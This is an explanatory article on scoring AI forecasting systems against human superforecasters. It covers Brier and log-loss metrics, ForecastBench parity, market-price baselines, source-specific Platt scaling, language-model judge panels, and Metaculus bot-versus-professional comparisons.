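The change of scale also moved the institute's expected date for models to match superforecasters from March to May 2027, although the forecasts and the ranking had not changed. The institute had fitted a straight line to the best models' scores over time, and a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Cutting a Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15 adds 1.3 points to the index, while cutting it from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7.

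If the best Brier score had fallen from 0.143 to 0.103 in two years, or 0.020 a year, it would reach the superforecasters' 0.086 in about ten more months. On the index, the same two scores are 62.2% and 67.9%, and at that rate of 2.9 points a year, closing the remaining 2.8-point gap would take nearly twelve months. Any nonlinear rescaling can shift an extrapolation like this, whether or not the score is proper. Kučinskas and colleagues call the shift a modelling artefact and say they have no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on either scale. The 95% intervals around both dates were about two years wide, much wider than the two-month shift.

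In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment for differences between the questions.

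### Market prices as a baseline

That adjustment subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. For market questions, Murphy explains, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price. If m is the price, the adjusted score is

(p − y)² − (m − y)² + the average difficulty.

The correction doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't change which report is best. It also gives anyone who copies the market price the same adjusted score on every question. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, puts that score at 70.93 on the Brier Index. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher and Cassi's system 5.67 points higher, but 442 of the 527 entries scored significantly lower.

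Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that top systems may do little more than combine market prices, and notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the concern also applies to recalibration. If a model mostly repeats the market price, a curve fitted to its forecasts mostly corrects the market. Recalibrated forecasts should therefore be compared with the market price as well as with the model's original forecasts.

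### One Platt curve for many kinds of question

Murphy's forecasting system, BLF, searches the web in steps, and after each step a language model updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence. BLF combines five such runs and then applies Platt scaling on log-odds. Murphy tested it on 400 questions from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025. Many of the data questions ask about several dates, so the test covered 791 outcomes.

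These questions came from nine sources with very different base rates. Share prices rose about 58% of the time, but questions about whether a new vaccine would exist almost never resolved to yes. Murphy found that a single Platt curve for all sources pulled good extreme forecasts too far towards the middle. For example, a curve with no intercept and a slope of 0.6, chosen to correct overconfidence about share prices, would turn a correct 1% forecast about a vaccine into 6%.

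BLF instead adds a separate shift δₛ for each source:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = α + β ln(p/(1 − p)) + δₛ.

The fit minimises log-loss plus a penalty on the squared shifts, which keeps a source with few cases close to the common curve. In the example, a shift of −1.84 would bring the vaccine forecast back to 1%.

But a shift moves all of a source's log-odds in the same direction, which isn't enough for some sources. ForecastBench's Wikipedia questions include the vaccine questions and questions about swimming records, which resolved to yes 99% of the time. The shift that repairs a 1% forecast would turn a correct 99% into about 71%. Separate slopes, or separate shifts for each type of question, would fix this but need more data.

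Source-specific scaling beat the single curve in all of Murphy's settings, but neither kind of recalibration made a significant difference to BLF. The clear gain was for a simpler system that answered without searching. Showing it the base rates had lowered its Brier Index on data questions from 59.8% to 51.9%, and source-specific scaling recovered 5.0 points. Even that gain may be overstated, because Murphy fitted each correction on all the other outcomes, including other dates for the same question.

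Although both kinds of Platt scaling minimise log-loss, Murphy compares them on the Brier Index. The benefit would probably be larger on log-loss wherever the single curve worsens good extreme forecasts. Moving a correct forecast of 1% to 6% raises the expected Brier score by about 25% (from 0.0099 to 0.0124) but the expected log-loss by nearly 60% (from 0.056 to 0.089).

Khan and Misri found a similar problem in Laya, a model that picks from a list of options. It was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Fitting one temperature per group of questions lowered the average of the groups' ECEs from 0.143 to 0.073. These results are in ECE, so they don't show which correction would have the better log-loss or Brier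 score.

### Panels of language-model judges

Li reports both log-loss and the Brier score for panels of models that judge which of two answers is better. One test used 104 judges and 2,985 answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known correct choices. Majority vote uses the share of judges that prefer an answer as the probability that it is better. A Bayesian formula instead weights each judge by its accuracy on the calibration set and treats the judges' errors as independent.

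| Method on RewardBench | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.099 | 0.348 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.077 | 0.263 |
| Bayesian formula, all judges | 0.062 | 0.411 |
| Bayesian formula, best five judges | 0.039 | 0.214 |
| Bayesian formula, best three judges | 0.040 | 0.200 |

With all the judges, the Bayesian formula beats majority vote and temperature scaling on the Brier score but loses to both on log-loss, probably because related judges make the same mistakes. The formula counts each repeated mistake as new evidence, which makes its forecasts far too confident.

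The formula picks the right answer 93.6% of the time. If it gave every verdict a probability of 99.9%, the most that Li's clipping allows, its Brier score would be 0.064 and its log-loss 0.44. The actual scores are close to these, so it must have given most of its wrong verdicts probabilities at or near that limit. The log-loss ranking therefore depends on where Li set the limit. If every verdict were given 99% instead, the log-loss would be about 0.30, which is better than majority vote but still worse than temperature scaling.

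Li also compares calibrators applied to the Bayesian formula's output, but mostly by log-loss. On RewardBench, temperature scaling reached 0.229, Platt scaling 0.022 and a regularised form of beta calibration 0.006. On JudgeBench, a smaller benchmark of 350 pairs, Platt scaling did slightly better than beta calibration (0.012 against 0.016). A separate test on JudgeBench gives both scores and fits the formula and the calibrator on different cases:

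| Method on JudgeBench | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| All judges, uncalibrated | 0.230 | 1.219 |
| All judges, Platt scaling | 0.230 | 1.219 |
| Best five judges, beta calibration | 0.034 | 0.126 |
| Best ten judges, beta calibration | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| All judges, beta calibration | 0.018 | 0.084 |

Log-loss and the Brier score rank the methods in the same order here, but the results after calibration look too good. Beta calibration raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%, even though the calibrator receives only one number per pair. It maps that number through a rising curve, which can change verdicts only by moving the cut-off between them. Li's isotonic regression reached a log-loss of 0.001, the best score possible with the clipping. Li attributes this to overfitting, but overfitting should make the log-loss on new cases worse.

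A simpler explanation is that nearly all the labels have the same value, perhaps because the data always list the better answer first. A flexible calibrator could then score almost perfectly by always choosing the first answer. If so, these results provide very little evidence about which calibrator to use. The reversal on RewardBench doesn't have this problem, because majority vote, temperature scaling and the Bayesian formula all treat the two answers symmetrically.

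### How platforms reward bold and cautious forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting site, scores people and automated forecasters ("bots") by logarithmic rules. Murphy gives the formula for its baseline score on a yes/no question. If r is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, the score is

100 × (log₂ r + 1).

Higher is better, 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right outcome earns 100. ForecastBench scores people and models by Brier score. Putting the Brier score on the same scale, so that 50% again earns 0 and a perfect forecast 100, makes the two easier to compare:

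| Probability given to what happened | Metaculus baseline score | Rescaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 99% | 98.6 | 99.96 |
| 90% | 84.8 | 96 |
| 10% | −232 | −224 |
| 1% | −564 | −292 |
| 0.1% | −897 | −299 |

The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, but they treat people who misjudge their own accuracy differently. Someone who says 99% instead of 90% improves their expected Brier score if the event is more than 94.5% likely, but improves their expected log score only if it is more than 96.0% likely. A bold forecaster with a few bad misses can therefore rank well on the Brier score, which ForecastBench uses, and badly on the log score, which Metaculus uses. This happened under the two rules to one of the ten forecasters in the Merkle and Steyvers study.

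Metaculus also uses a peer score. For yes/no questions, this is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome and the average of the other forecasters' logarithms. The score is still strictly proper because the other forecasts don't depend on the forecaster's own.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that 38% of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament capped how extreme their forecasts could be. Among the winners, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with the score. The synthesis suggests that one confident misreading of a question can erase a season's gains, which fits the logarithmic scores in the table. But a correlation in a survey of bot makers doesn't prove that capping improved the scores, since developers who cap forecasts may also be more careful in other ways.

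### Would log-loss favour cautious models?

Language models have sometimes avoided very high and very low probabilities even when the evidence supported them. One conjecture is that they would therefore compare better with human crowds under log-loss than under the Brier score, because log-loss penalizes the crowd's confident mistakes more heavily.

The conjecture holds only if the crowd is overconfident, and even then switching metrics may not change which forecaster scores better. Suppose the crowd gives a group of events a 2% chance and a model gives them 8%. The model has the better expected Brier score if more than 5% of the events happen, and the better expected log-loss if more than about 4.4% do. The two metrics therefore favor different forecasters only when between about 4.4% and 5% of the events happen. If the crowd's 2% is correct, the model has the worse expected score on both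 metrics.

The Metaculus results don't support the conjecture, though they don't refute it either. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared a team of its best bots with a team of professional forecasters, using peer scores:

| Quarter | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
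| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The professionals outscored the bots in every quarter under a logarithmic rule, although the Q4 2024 interval includes zero. On yes/no questions, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The bots were compared with professionals rather than ordinary crowds, and the synthesis gives no Brier scores for the same comparisons, so the bots might have lost by more or less under that metric.

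Comparing these defeats with the parity on ForecastBench also doesn't show that log-loss favours people, because the ForecastBench result came a year later, with newer models and different questions. Not all bots are cautious, either. Developers told Metaculus that their bots sometimes mistook open questions for resolved ones and gave near-certain answers, which log-loss penalises most heavily when they are wrong.

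Recalibrating only one side can also decide a comparison. The synthesis describes a test by Phan and colleagues on 177 past Metaculus questions, in which a model had a Brier score of 0.0999 and the human crowd 0.0952. Platt scaling lowered the model's score to 0.0934, which put it ahead, but nobody applied Platt scaling to the crowd. Human forecasts can gain from it too, as Turner and colleagues found with their volunteers. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have to recalibrate both sides or neither, and report the Brier score and log-loss on the same questions with the same clipping limit.
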